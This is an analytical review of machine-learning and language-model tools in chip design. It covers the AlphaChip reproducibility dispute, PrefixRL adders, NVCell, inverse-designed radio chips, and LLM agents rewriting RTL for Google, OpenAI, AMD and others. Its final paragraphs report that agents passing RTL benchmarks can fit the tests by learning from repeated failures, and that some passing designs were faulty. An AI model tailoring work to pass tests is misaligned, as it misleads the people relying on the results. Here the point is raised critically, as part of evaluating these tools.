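Goldie and colleagues made five main complaints about the 2023 study, the most serious being that the group hadn't pre-trained the agent. The group hadn't done so because Google had not released a pre-trained model or the blocks used to train it, and because, according to Google's own documentation, training from scratch matched or beat the paper's results on Ariane. The rerun suggests that the complaint was partly right. On Ariane, the untrained agent improved about as fast as the pre-trained one. On the two larger designs, pre-training cut the finished wirelength by 6 to 31%, and on the 7-nanometre MemPool Group the untrained agent never produced a usable result. The 2023 study therefore understated AlphaChip's performance on large designs. But the results in the table come from the pre-trained agent, so a lack of pre-training doesn't explain its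 ranking there.

One part of this complaint is unresolved. Google pre-trains its agents on TPU blocks and then uses them to lay out other TPU blocks, whereas the released agent, also pre-trained on TPU blocks, had to lay out unfamiliar processors. The San Diego group tried to imitate Google's practice by pre-training on seven flipped or shifted copies of the target design. This gave worse results than Google's released agent, and on MemPool Group the training failed whenever the set had five or more copies. However, copies of one design are a poor substitute for 20 different designs, which only Google has.

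The second complaint was that the agent had only 26 experience collectors, 20 times fewer than the 512 in Google's paper. The rerun used 256, half of Google's number. More collectors bring in scored layouts faster, but the group cites 2022 Google research by Yue and colleagues as evidence that extra collectors shorten the training without improving the outcome. The group estimated that its set-up was 2.6 times slower than Google's and let the agent run longer to compensate.

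The third was that the group had used eight GPUs instead of 16, as it did again in the rerun. Goldie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yue and colleagues as evidence that more GPUs improve the result, but that experiment stops at eight. Yue and colleagues, who included Goldie and Mirhoseini, also recommended the eight-GPU set-up. The best check is Google's Ariane, on which Google had published a cost of 0.787. The San Diego runs reached lower costs, 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pre-training, so the agent seems to have had enough computing power and these two complaints look answered.

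The fourth complaint was that the group had stopped training too early. Goldie and colleagues found that the training curves for four of the six modern test cases had not levelled off. The group had trained for 200 rounds, as Google's instructions suggested. In the rerun it allowed 400 and, for the larger designs, up to two more attempts when a run failed. Some runs still failed, and the same program could succeed once and fail the next time with identical settings on the same machine. The group has done what outsiders can reasonably do, but it didn't find out why runs fail, and Google's engineers may know how to prevent it.

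The fifth objection was that 45- and 12-nanometre chips don't represent modern ones. Below about 10 nanometres, factories often print a single layer in several passes, and wiring becomes congested at lower densities. The 7-nanometre tests gave the same ranking. They also weaken the argument that AlphaChip's score predicted final quality so poorly because the earlier tests used an old process. Among 30 layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, the score had a correlation of 0.40 with finished wirelength but only 0.05 with the timing of the slowest path.

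The group considers all these complaints closed, but it hasn't fully answered the last one. Its 7-nanometre process is an academic model that no factory uses, and Google's Ariane is far smaller than a TPU block and has macros of only one size. Goldie and colleagues themselves note that no open designs exist for the most advanced processes. Unless Google releases a TPU block or something close to it, outsiders can't settle whether AlphaChip is stronger on the chips it was built for.

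Goldie and colleagues also called it unfair to compare a 2020 method with a closed commercial tool released years later, which might have borrowed from their work. The San Diego group then ran the 2019 version of Cadence's placer on the 7-nanometre Ariane, and its layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's. RePlAce did have the advantage of being newer, since the rerun used a version from 2024.

Goldie and colleagues were clearly right on one disputed point, that AlphaChip doesn't need a rough initial layout from commercial software. The 2023 study had found that AlphaChip's results depended on such a layout, which Google used when grouping the standard cells and hadn't mentioned in its paper. Without it, key figures worsened by 7 to 10%. But Goldie and colleagues skipped the step on a TPU block and saw no loss, and the San Diego group found no loss either when it tried four alternatives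 with the newer code.

Google now recommends DREAMPlace, a faster program than its original one, for placing the standard cells during training. The San Diego group also left this out of its main comparison, because it wanted to test the 2021 claims. It ran a separate experiment with DREAMPlace, but the journal's reviewers advised against including it in the paper. The table therefore measures the method Google published, which may be weaker than the one Google uses now.

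### What Nature and the court decided

In September 2023, Nature attached a note to Google's paper warning that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. Kahng's commentary was retracted at about the same time, after new information about Google's methods changed his assessment. The investigation ended in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's message that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, Nature removed the note and published an addendum describing the initial layout and other details.

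Markov objects that the addendum's only new results came from one more private TPU block, so outsiders could not check them. Nature's decision is evidence against the accusations of misconduct, but much weaker evidence about how AlphaChip compares with Cadence's software, a comparison the 2021 paper never claimed to make.

In March 2022 Google fired Chatterjee, who sued in May. The *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) accuses Google of making fraudulent statements about the method. According to Markov, Chatterjee also alleged that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before submitting the paper. Google's side produced a sworn statement from an investigator, who recalled Chatterjee admitting there was no evidence of fraud.

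In July 2023, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss Chatterjee's claims of wrongful termination and retaliation, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). The ruling meant only that the claims would be legally sufficient if they were true. Google and Chatterjee settled in May 2024, so no court ruled on whether the paper was accurate.

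### Newer placers and tougher tests

Since 2021, researchers have built many other learned placers, and *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven. For years, most papers on them compared estimated wirelengths on old contest circuits, which often lack the data needed to calculate timing and power. *See it to Place it* (2026) reports that running the full set of design tools can also take weeks in realistic settings.

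More papers now carry layouts through to final power, performance and area. Markov cites an early example from 2024, in which Wang and colleagues compared seven methods on 20 circuits. The learned placers did worse than RePlAce, DREAMPlace and AutoDMP, a program that searches for good DREAMPlace settings. Wang and colleagues couldn't obtain results for AlphaChip. *RollPlace* (2026) follows their ChiPBench procedure and ranks five placers on the timing of the slowest path, the total time by which paths miss their deadlines, the number of late paths, power and area.

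*BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) scores layouts both on quick wirelength estimates and on power, performance and area (PPA). Quick scores can be very misleading. On Google's Ariane, the Cadence layout did much worse on AlphaChip's score (0.946 against 0.761, where lower is better), yet it needed 21% less wire once the standard cells were in place.

Newer comparisons of chip placers usually leave out AlphaChip. *Re²MaP* (2025), for example, compares a new placer with seven others, none of them AlphaChip, on seven 45-nanometre designs after full routing. Two of those seven placers are learned, and each was trained from scratch on every design for about eight hours. That is the same handicap Goldie and colleagues complained about, so a poor result for those two wouldn't show how much training on earlier chips could help.

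Developers have also moved away from AlphaChip's approach of filling an empty chip one macro at a time. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises that approach for learning slowly from each attempt, and proposes learning the reward from human experts' layouts. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) trains an agent to adjust an existing layout. *MacroAgent* (2026) uses a language-model agent to design algorithms that remove overlaps from DREAMPlace layouts, and compares the results with Cadence's placer on the San Diego test chips. In these last two methods, learning improves a conventional placer's layout, so any gain is easier to measure.

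In each of these papers, a team promotes its own method and chooses the rivals, so the comparisons aren't neutral. Industry opinion isn't neutral either. Thomas Andersen, a vice-president at Synopsys, which sells the conventional alternative, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in core design algorithms hadn't really worked. But as of November 2025, the San Diego group knew of no published work in which outsiders had reproduced Google's 2021 claims.

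### Useful in production, unproven against the best

Google has put AlphaChip's layouts into several generations of TPU, which is good evidence that they meet a demanding team's standards. Markov suggests that Google may have used its own tool out of loyalty, on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project and say the TPU team took a long time to trust the method. Their account better fits the growing number of blocks Google uses AlphaChip for. Still, production use doesn't show whether Cadence's placer would have produced better layouts for the same blocks.

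In Google's 2020 blind study, AlphaChip beat two commercial tools on TPU blocks, the opposite of what the San Diego group found. Both results could be right. Google had trained its agent on TPU blocks, and Markov infers that those blocks were less tightly packed than typical commercial designs, which would leave more room for placement on a coarse grid. The two studies may also have used different tools and settings.

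Google could easily narrow the disagreement by running its best version of AlphaChip on the San Diego test chips. Madden argues that a good result there would astonish everyone and end the argument. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results in 2024, but they didn't provide any. Companies withhold results for many reasons, so this is only mild evidence that the results would be disappointing.

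On the public evidence, AlphaChip is a workable placer, but it produces longer wirelength than the best commercial software and takes far longer to run. It may have a real advantage on TPU blocks, but only Google can confirm that. Google's reported wirelength savings of 3 to 6% are relative to human experts. The gain from machine learning should be measured against the best tool Google could have used instead, and in the San Diego tests the commercial software beat the human experts on wirelength in all nine cases.

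## What do specialised learning tools achieve in the rest of chip design?

Learning tools have made circuits in small, well-defined parts of a chip up to 30% smaller than older methods could, and they finish some jobs in days that take people months. Each tool does a single task, and most score their work with software that engineers already trust, unlike AlphaChip, which uses a quick wirelength score. The published evidence is strongest for adders and standard cells and weakest for the commercial tools, which chip companies use most.

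### Searching over the settings of the design software

The programs that synthesise, place and route a chip have many settings, such as how tightly to pack the cells or how much extra power to use for speed. Engineers traditionally pick settings from experience, run the software and adjust them based on the result. They can't try every combination, because twenty settings with four options each give about a trillion, and one run on a large block can take a day.

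Synopsys's DSO.ai, launched in 2020, and Cadence's Cerebrus, launched in 2021, automate this routine. The optimiser proposes a batch of, say, 30 combinations, and the ordinary design software runs them all on separate machines. The optimiser then combines the PPA figures of each finished layout into a score, using weights that the engineers choose. If the best layouts mostly came from looser packing, the next batch will include more combinations with looser packing, along with a few very different ones in case the early pattern was misleading. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or time runs out.

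These optimisers do not change the placement and routing algorithms. Their results are easy to trust because each layout comes from the usual software and goes through the usual checks. However, they can try only a small number of layouts. Thirty machines that each finish one run a day produce 420 layouts in two weeks, while AlphaChip trains on tens of thousands.

The best-known results come from the vendors' own announcements. In February 2023, Synopsys said that customers had taped out 100 commercial chips with DSO.ai. One of them, the memory maker SK hynix, credited the tool with a 15% reduction in cell area and a 5% smaller die on a recent project. When Cadence launched Cerebrus, Samsung's chip-manufacturing business reported power savings of more than 8% on some critical blocks, achieved in a few days instead of many months.

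The tools probably have some benefit, since customers keep paying for them, but these figures are hard to interpret. The vendors chose which customers to quote, the customers chose which blocks to mention, and outsiders can't see how good the earlier layouts were. Some of the gain must come from running the software hundreds of times. Isolating the value of learning would require comparing the optimiser with randomly chosen settings over the same number of runs, and the announcements contain no such comparison.

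Vendors have since extended AI to other steps. In April 2026, Synopsys (2026) said that an AI agent that helps engineers run its layout software improves PPA on TSMC's A14 process. In May, Synopsys (2026) reported that customers were testing manufactured chips for defects up to 20% more efficiently. Both are again the vendor's own claims, and the 20% is a best case.

### Adders

Processors contain many adders, which are circuits that add two binary numbers. A person adding on paper works from right to left, because each column may pass a carry to the next. A circuit can do the same, but then the last column can't be finished until all the others are done. Faster adders work out the carries for several groups of columns at once and then combine the results.

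Take four columns with inputs x<sub>0</sub> to x<sub>3</sub>, and let ∘ stand for merging two neighbouring groups. The simplest adder computes

y<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>1</sub> ∘ x<sub>0</sub>, then y<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> ∘ y<sub>1</sub>, then y<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>3</sub> ∘ y<sub>2</sub>

which takes three merges, one after another. A faster adder computes y<sub>1</sub> and z = x<sub>3</sub> ∘ x<sub>2</sub> at the same time, and then y<sub>2</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> ∘ y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>3</sub> = z ∘ y<sub>1</sub> at the same time. It needs four merges but only two steps, so it is larger and quicker. With 32 columns there are 465 optional merges, which allow up to 2<sup>465</sup> (about 10<sup>140</sup>) combinations, although many of them aren't valid adders.

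In *PrefixRL*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues at Nvidia (2022) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to search this space. The agent starts from one of two textbook adders and adds or deletes one merge at a time. After each edit, a simple routine restores any missing merges, so the circuit always adds correctly. An open-source synthesis program then builds the circuit from standard cells, optimises it for four different speed targets, and reports its area and delay. The reward is the reduction in area and in delay.

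For every possible edit, a neural network estimates the total reduction in area (Q<sub>area</sub>) and in delay (Q<sub>delay</sub>) that will follow. The agent picks the edit with the highest value of

w<sub>area</sub> × Q<sub>area</sub> + w<sub>delay</sub> × Q<sub>delay</sub>

where the two weights add up to one. The team trained agents with 15 different weightings to get a range of adders, from small and slow to large and fast. A gain that arrives one edit later counts for 75% of its value. An edit that adds 2 units of area now but allows a saving of 4 units on the next edit is therefore worth −2 + 0.75 × 4 = 1, and the agent will accept it.

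Roy and colleagues compared the agent's 32-bit adders with three textbook designs and with adders from simulated annealing and from an exhaustive search of a reduced space. They compared the 64-bit adders with the textbook designs and 1,100 adders from an earlier machine-learning method. At equal delay, the agent's 32-bit adders were 2 to 8% smaller over most of the range of delays, and its 64-bit adders were 12 to 20% smaller in the middle of the range. The largest reductions, 16.0% for 32 bits and 30.2% for 64 bits, came at very tight speed targets. Training the 64-bit agent took about five days, with 192 processes running the synthesis program in parallel.

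A harder test used a commercial synthesis tool and a factory's 8-nanometre cells, although the agent had trained only on open-source 45-nanometre ones. It compared seven of the agent's adders with those the commercial tool would have chosen, a stronger baseline than the textbook designs because engineers would otherwise use the tool's choices. The agent's adders were smaller and faster at every speed target except the tightest, where engineers struggle most and the commercial tool still did better. The agent also ignored power, which takes too long to simulate, and assumed that all the input bits arrive at the same moment. All the figures come from synthesis software rather than finished chips.

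To test how much the quality of the score matters, the team trained other agents on a simple formula in which each merge has an area of 1 and a delay that grows with the number of merges it feeds. On that formula, the agents' adders beat those from simulated annealing, with 11.7% less area at the fastest setting. But after real synthesis, the same adders were worse than those from the exhaustive search and a textbook design from 1960. The learning method was the same in both experiments, so the useful adders depended on a realistic score.

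Nvidia put the method into production. In July 2022, members of the team wrote that the company's Hopper graphics processor contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. An instance is one copy of a circuit, so the number of distinct designs is much smaller. Hopper has about 80 billion transistors, and the instance count doesn't show how much area or power the method saved across the whole chip.

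### Standard cells

Each new manufacturing process needs its own library of standard cells, and large chip companies employ teams to draw them. All cells in a library have the same height, so a designer saves area by making a cell narrower. This is hard because design rules limit how close together pieces of metal can be and which shapes they can take.

Ren, Fojtik and Khailany (2021), also at Nvidia, automated the drawing in *NVCell*. Simulated annealing first arranges the transistors in two rows. A genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good solutions and makes random changes, then connects them with wires. A reinforcement-learning agent then repairs broken design rules by adding small pieces of metal. It receives a small penalty for each piece and a large reward for each reduction in violations. A separate program checks the rules, so engineers don't have to translate them into equations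 for the agent.

The agent trained on a single cell, a flip-flop, which stores one bit. It then worked on every other cell the team tried. Ren and colleagues explain that rule violations arise between pieces of metal that are close together, so the same local patterns recur from cell to cell.

On an industrial library of more than 1,000 single-row cells, NVCell produced error-free layouts for over 92%. Of these layouts, 15% were narrower than the library's own, fewer than 2% were wider, and the rest were the same width. The 15% figure overstates NVCell's advantage because the library's designers hadn't tried to make every cell as narrow as possible. Still, matching a professional library on most cells is a good result. Most cells took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

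Learning mainly made NVCell's layout process faster and more reliable. A second agent learned to place transistors in seconds, while simulated annealing could take over an hour on complicated cells. The agent matched the annealing result on 84% of the cells outside its training set, and its layouts were 1.3% wider on average. A neural network that predicts whether an arrangement can be wired let NVCell complete another 9.5% of the cells.

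Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that moving the cell library to a new process had taken about ten people most of a year, and that the tool did most of the work in days on a few graphics processors. People finished the cells it couldn't handle. According to *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024), automated tools still struggled to produce competitive versions of complex cells that store data, though adding a language model made some 2-nanometre cells up to 19.4% smaller.

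### Radio chips

Phones, car radars and satellite links use radio-frequency chips to send and receive signals. At tens of gigahertz, the shape of the metal on the chip affects the signal as much as the transistors do. A bend or a gap can store energy, reflect part of the signal or shift its timing. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes, such as spirals and straight lines, and use slow electromagnetic simulations to adjust their sizes.

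Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton reverses the process, an approach called inverse design. The engineer specifies how much of the signal entering at each connection should come out at each of the others, and software searches for a metal pattern that does this. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or empty, allows 2<sup>400</sup> (about 10<sup>120</sup>) patterns. Simulating them all would take far too long, so the group trained a neural network on simulated patterns to predict the behaviour of new ones. The search uses these quick predictions, and engineers fully simulate the most promising designs before manufacture.

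*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes an amplifier with an output network made this way. It delivers 16.7 to 19.5 dBm, or roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts, from 30 to 94 gigahertz. Its power-added efficiency, the share of the supplied power that it turns into extra signal power, is 16 to 24.7%. The impressive part is the bandwidth, with a top frequency more than three times the bottom one.

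The group has since automated more of the work in *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), where a reinforcement-learning agent chooses the circuit and its component values, and inverse design supplies the metal shapes. The group also made and measured chips designed this way. A newer model, of the type used to generate images, produces a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes, according to *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026), a summary of an article by Sengupta.

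Accounts differ on how these chips compare with human designs. Toohey reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports more cautiously that the layouts matched the work of experienced engineers and sometimes outperformed it. Both rely on the Princeton group's own results, but other teams have also made the basic method work on real hardware. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) paired a neural network with a genetic algorithm, then built and measured two amplifiers.

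A group at the University of Southern California got similar-looking chips without machine learning. Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student, and Hossein Hashemi start with a simple shape, flip one square of metal at random and run a full simulation. They keep the change only if the circuit improves. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), the university's own account, reports that their amplifiers exceeded 30% efficiency and that a commercial factory made them with its standard process. The search takes between a few days and two weeks, compared with six months to a year for an expert team.

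Chenna's program uses up to seven layers of metal, and Chenna estimates that it would take decades to simulate enough examples to train a neural network for such designs. The Princeton and California figures cover different frequency ranges, so they don't show which method is better. They suggest that much of the improvement comes from abandoning familiar shapes, and that the neural network mainly adds speed.

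The drawback is that engineers can't explain why the designs work. Chenna told Gruet that "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work", and Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, couldn't explain it either. If a conventional amplifier comes back from the factory tuned to the wrong frequency, an engineer can often trace the fault to one coil and resize it. In a pattern like a QR code, no single part has a separate job, so the engineer may have to run the search again. Princeton's software lets engineers choose more conventional layouts, which are easier to debug but may perform less well. Engineers still have to define the requirements and verify the result, even as language-model agents begin to run the simulators themselves, as one did in *TACS-RF* (Nagulu, 2026).

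### Good scores and narrow tasks

These tasks suit learning because a program can check an answer quickly and the result is informative. Synthesising a 64-bit adder at four speeds takes about 36 seconds, and a layout either passes the design rules or fails them. Radio designers can use an approximate score during the search because they simulate the best designs properly afterwards. The settings optimisers accept a slower score than AlphaChip does to get a more realistic one.

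A narrow task also limits both the damage from failure and the benefit from success. If NVCell can't draw a cell, a person draws it, and the rest of the library is unaffected. But if adders took up 2% of a chip and shrank by 16%, the chip would shrink by only about 0.3%. Improving standard cells helps more, because a chip repeats the common ones many thousands of times. The most striking designs are for radio amplifiers, but they don't improve the arithmetic in an AI accelerator.

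## Can language models design circuits?

Language models can already shrink circuits in commercial chips, and they can write new circuits when engineers supply good tests. They are much less reliable at writing the tests. Chip teams can use the same general models that write ordinary software, because RTL is code too. A single model can therefore work on both adders and memory controllers, while Nvidia's PrefixRL can only design adders.

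### Making a circuit smaller without changing its output

Suppose a circuit has to add either b or c to a number a, depending on a control signal s. An engineer could write this as

y = a + b if s is 1, or a + c if s is 0

A literal version has two adders and a selector that picks one of the two sums. But the circuit could also choose first and add once:

y = a + (b if s is 1, or c if s is 0)

With 8-bit inputs and only NAND gates, which are among the smallest standard cells, the simplest adder needs nine gates per bit, or 72 in total, and the selector needs 25. The first version uses two adders and the selector, for a total of 169 gates. The second uses one adder and the selector, for a total of 97, which is 43% fewer. Both versions give the same output for every input.

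The smaller version isn't always better, because s has to pass through the selector and then the adder, rather than the selector alone. If s arrives late in the clock cycle, the result may not be ready before the cycle ends. Synthesis software already makes changes this simple, so a language model helps only if it finds changes that the software misses.

Engineers also have to check that a rewritten circuit still does the same thing. The 8-bit example has 25 input bits and about 34 million possible inputs, which a computer could try one by one. With 32-bit numbers there are about 10<sup>29</sup>, so engineers use an equivalence checker, the same kind of program that compares a netlist with its RTL. It connects the old and new circuits to the same inputs and either finds a counterexample (an input that makes their outputs differ) or proves that none exists. It sometimes runs out of time, and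 large multipliers are known to be hard for it.

These tools work together in a loop. The model receives the RTL and a goal, such as less area at the same clock speed, and rewrites part of the code. The equivalence checker determines whether the new circuit behaves the same as the old one. If it does, synthesis software builds the new circuit and reports its PPA. The model then receives the scores, or the counterexample if the check failed, and tries again.

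*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from imec, a Belgian chip research centre. A separate program, not the model, runs the tools and ranks each new design, keeping it only if it ranks strictly higher than the best one so far. The model has up to six rounds to improve a rejected design, because some good changes need an intermediate step that makes things worse, but the result must still beat the best design. If the search stalls, the system starts again with new drafts. In 18 cases where the first attempt had failed, a fresh start solved 12, while a longer first attempt with the same budget solved five.

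The team also used the loop to shrink a small encryption circuit. A language model had written the first version, which contained a large single-step divider. The loop replaced it with a small divider that subtracts repeatedly, and used one subtractor for two jobs. After 1,492 evaluations costing $55, the standard cells took up 68% less area and each calculation took 60 clock cycles instead of 229. These gains are relative to a naive design, so they are a poor guide to how much the loop would improve an expert's circuit.

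The most useful result was finding a bug that made the circuit ignore a new start signal if the signal lasted only one cycle and arrived just as the previous calculation was finishing. The simulations missed the bug because they always left a gap between calculations. A formal tool that checks every legal sequence of inputs up to a fixed length found it, and the model fixed it by changing eight lines.

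### Google's TPU circuit

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models, in May 2025. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on an arithmetic circuit from the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. Engineers had already optimised it heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed the rewrite was correct, and Google included it in the design of an upcoming TPU.

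Designers can easily leave in unnecessary bits by accident. The sum of two 8-bit numbers is at most 510, which fits into nine bits. If the designer allows ten, the tenth is always zero, but the chip may still have a wire and a register for it. Every later circuit that uses the sum may also be one bit wider than necessary.

The 2025 technical paper on AlphaEvolve reported that the ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would have been about as good without AlphaEvolve. The rewrite still showed that a language model could find a correct improvement in a circuit that experts had already worked on.

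Google now regularly uses the system to optimise the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding what a fast memory should discard when it is full, a task that would have taken people months. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described an AlphaEvolve circuit in the new TPUs as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. If he means the 2025 circuit, this is a generous description of a simple rewrite. Google DeepMind hasn't published area, power or speed figures for its work on TPU circuits, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

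### OpenAI's results on Jalapeño and AMD chips

OpenAI published much more detail on 18 November 2026. It began using its models on Jalapeño in early 2025. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), identifies the early model as GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models.

The models worked on the two parts of the chip that do most of the arithmetic. In the vector units, which carry out the same operation on many numbers at once, they found savings in the adders and multipliers, the circuits that convert between number formats, and those that calculate special functions. They tried different ways of arranging the logic and dividing a calculation into clock cycles. Some changes let several operations share a circuit or reduced the storage needed for intermediate results. The design team estimates that the models' changes cut the standard-cell area of the vector units by about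 13%.

The estimated saving in the matrix units, which multiply large tables of numbers, was about 10%. In the clearest example, a redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area after synthesis and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. Shrinking a circuit usually slows it down, so a gain in both size and speed suggests that the original design was some way from optimal. Part of the area saving may come from removing the registers that a two-cycle multiplier needs to hold its intermediate result between cycles. The models also made one of the adders about 15% smaller while keeping its two-cycle delay.

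OpenAI's engineers tested the first manufactured chips and confirmed that the changed circuits worked. This is stronger evidence than most results in this field have, because a circuit that looks good in synthesis can still fail when manufactured. The tests did not confirm how much area the changes saved. The 13% and 10% figures also cover only the standard cells in those units, not the chip's memories or anything outside the units.

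OpenAI also applied its models to chips made by AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. The models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, including circuits for arithmetic, control and moving data. Synopsys tools then checked that the new versions behaved like the old ones and measured the trade-offs between power, performance and area (PPA). OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% over designs AMD had already carefully optimised. It describes this as about a year's worth of progress in under five months.

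AMD has put some of the changes into designs it recently sent to the factory and added others to the production files for later chips. It has also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on important blocks of its next flagship processor. AMD's decision to use the circuits is more persuasive than the 14%, because changing a design that already works is a large risk for a chip company.

The 14% is hard to interpret because it is the best result, not the average, and a single PPA figure doesn't show whether the block became smaller, faster or more efficient. OpenAI is also the only source for the AMD results. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良* (2026), found no matching statement from AMD and notes that OpenAI did not name the products or their release dates. Even so, these results are harder to dismiss than a comparison with textbook circuits, because AMD's engineers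 had probably already found the easy improvements.

### Two processor cores as a test

Commercial designs are secret, so OpenAI also tested its models on two open-source processor cores, which other researchers can download. Both use RISC-V, a free and open set of processor instructions. PicoRV32 is a small core for reconfigurable chips, and Ibex is an embedded core used in OpenTitan, an open security-chip project.

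In the first test, each model received a core's RTL and had to make the core execute more instructions per second. A simulation checked whether the new core gave correct results. A design scored zero if it failed this check or took up more than 16 times the original area. For the others, OpenAI calculated

throughput = instructions per clock cycle × maximum clock frequency

OpenAI measured instructions per cycle on programs that the model hadn't seen and used design software to estimate clock speed. A core's throughput is the product of the two, so a core that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 800 megahertz has a throughput of 400 million instructions per second. OpenAI gave the best throughput under the same conditions a score of 1.0 and scored the others in proportion. If the best core reached 800 million instructions per second, this one would score 0.5.

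A model's final score was its average over all its runs, including zeros for failed runs, so the score reflected reliability as well as skill. A model that always produces a core half as fast as the best one gets the same score as a model that matches the best core half the time and fails the rest.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both cores, using about 112,000 tokens per run (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI's cheaper line, also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores. The improvement between generations is large, but some of it could come from newer models breaking the core less often.

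In the second test, the models received written requirements and a template for connecting the core to the rest of a system, but no existing design. They had to decide how data would move through the core and how many stages each instruction would go through. On both cores, all five models scored higher when they started from the requirements than when they improved the existing RTL. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. The two tests together included 9,881 graded runs.

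Surprisingly, starting from nothing was easier, and OpenAI suggests a partial explanation. A model that writes a new core can leave out features of the original, such as performance counters and extra instructions, that hardly affect speed on the test programs. The faster core would not be an improvement for a customer who needs those features. OpenAI also says that a more realistic test would set a tighter area limit and check timing after physical layout. The limit of 16 times the original area is very loose for cores valued mainly for being small. The frequency estimate may be too high, especially for a large core with long wires, because it is made before the wires are laid out.

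*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) warns that short tests of a processor design can miss slowdowns that appear only in longer runs, as the processor's internal prediction and scheduling circuits fill up with data. A full-length simulation of one design can take hours, so the project loads each candidate onto a reconfigurable chip, measures long runs there and returns the results to the language model.

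### Redwood

In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots, drones and other low-power devices. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company's AI system generated all of the RTL, test environments, drivers and low-level software, and finished design and verification in under two weeks. The company also says it can regenerate, recheck and reinstall the hardware within 48 hours of most changes to the specification.

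Redwood runs on an AMD Versal field-programmable gate array (FPGA) and has not yet been manufactured as its own chip. An FPGA contains general-purpose logic blocks whose connections engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. Engineers often test designs on FPGAs because they don't need to make masks or wait for the factory, but the designs run much slower than they would on a custom chip. Redwood runs at 250 megahertz on the FPGA and has run language models such as Qwen.

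The company compares Redwood with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. It reports 1.75 times the throughput at 1.9 times lower power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt. The Jetson figures are measurements, but the Redwood figures are projections of how the design would perform if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process like Jetson's. The company based its projections on FPGA measurements, which can show how many clock cycles a calculation takes, but can't directly show how fast the clock would run in custom silicon or how much power the chip would use. Both depend on the chip's layout, which Redwood doesn't have yet. Jetson is also a finished product that does other work besides running AI models.

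Redwood is still impressive for the speed of its design. Two people and an AI system produced a working accelerator in the time that a normal project might spend on planning. It is less convincing on quality, because the projected advantage could shrink considerably between the FPGA and a manufactured chip. The company says it finished verification with tests that exercised over 95% of the design's code and intended behaviour, and that the first version it loaded onto the FPGA had no bugs. Outsiders can't check these claims, and high test coverage is weaker evidence than it sounds.

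### Writing circuits is easier than checking them

Benchmarks for writing RTL are saturating quickly. The best systems solve more than 95% of the problems in the most widely used older benchmark, but those problems average only 16 lines of code, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). Nvidia's Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP) is harder. Its 783 problems include writing, modifying and debugging RTL, as well as writing tests. In March 2026, *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* still described leading models' scores on CVDP as relatively low.

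*Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) reports that by June an agent based on GPT-5.3 had solved every RTL problem it attempted from CVDP and three other benchmarks. It solved 47.8% after its first iteration and the rest through repeated attempts. In November, imec's ChipArc solved 89 of 92 CVDP tasks in which an agent can edit files and run tools, for about $1.19 in model fees per solved task. It also solved 73 of 75 tasks set inside larger projects, which typically had about 17,000 lines of RTL.

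These agents had a great advantage because they could run the benchmark's own tests and use the results to repair their designs. On a real project someone has to write the tests first, and a design can pass them and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 448 of the agents' designs that had passed the official CVDP tests and found that 31, or about 7%, were faulty. They had a correct design to compare against for only 216 of the 448, so the true number is probably higher. New tests they made from these mistakes caught 22 of the 31 faulty designs.

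Benchmarks can also be unfair to the models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, found tasks whose written description contradicts the test or leaves out details the model needs. An agent that gets a perfect score on such a benchmark may have done so partly by learning from repeated failures what the test expects.

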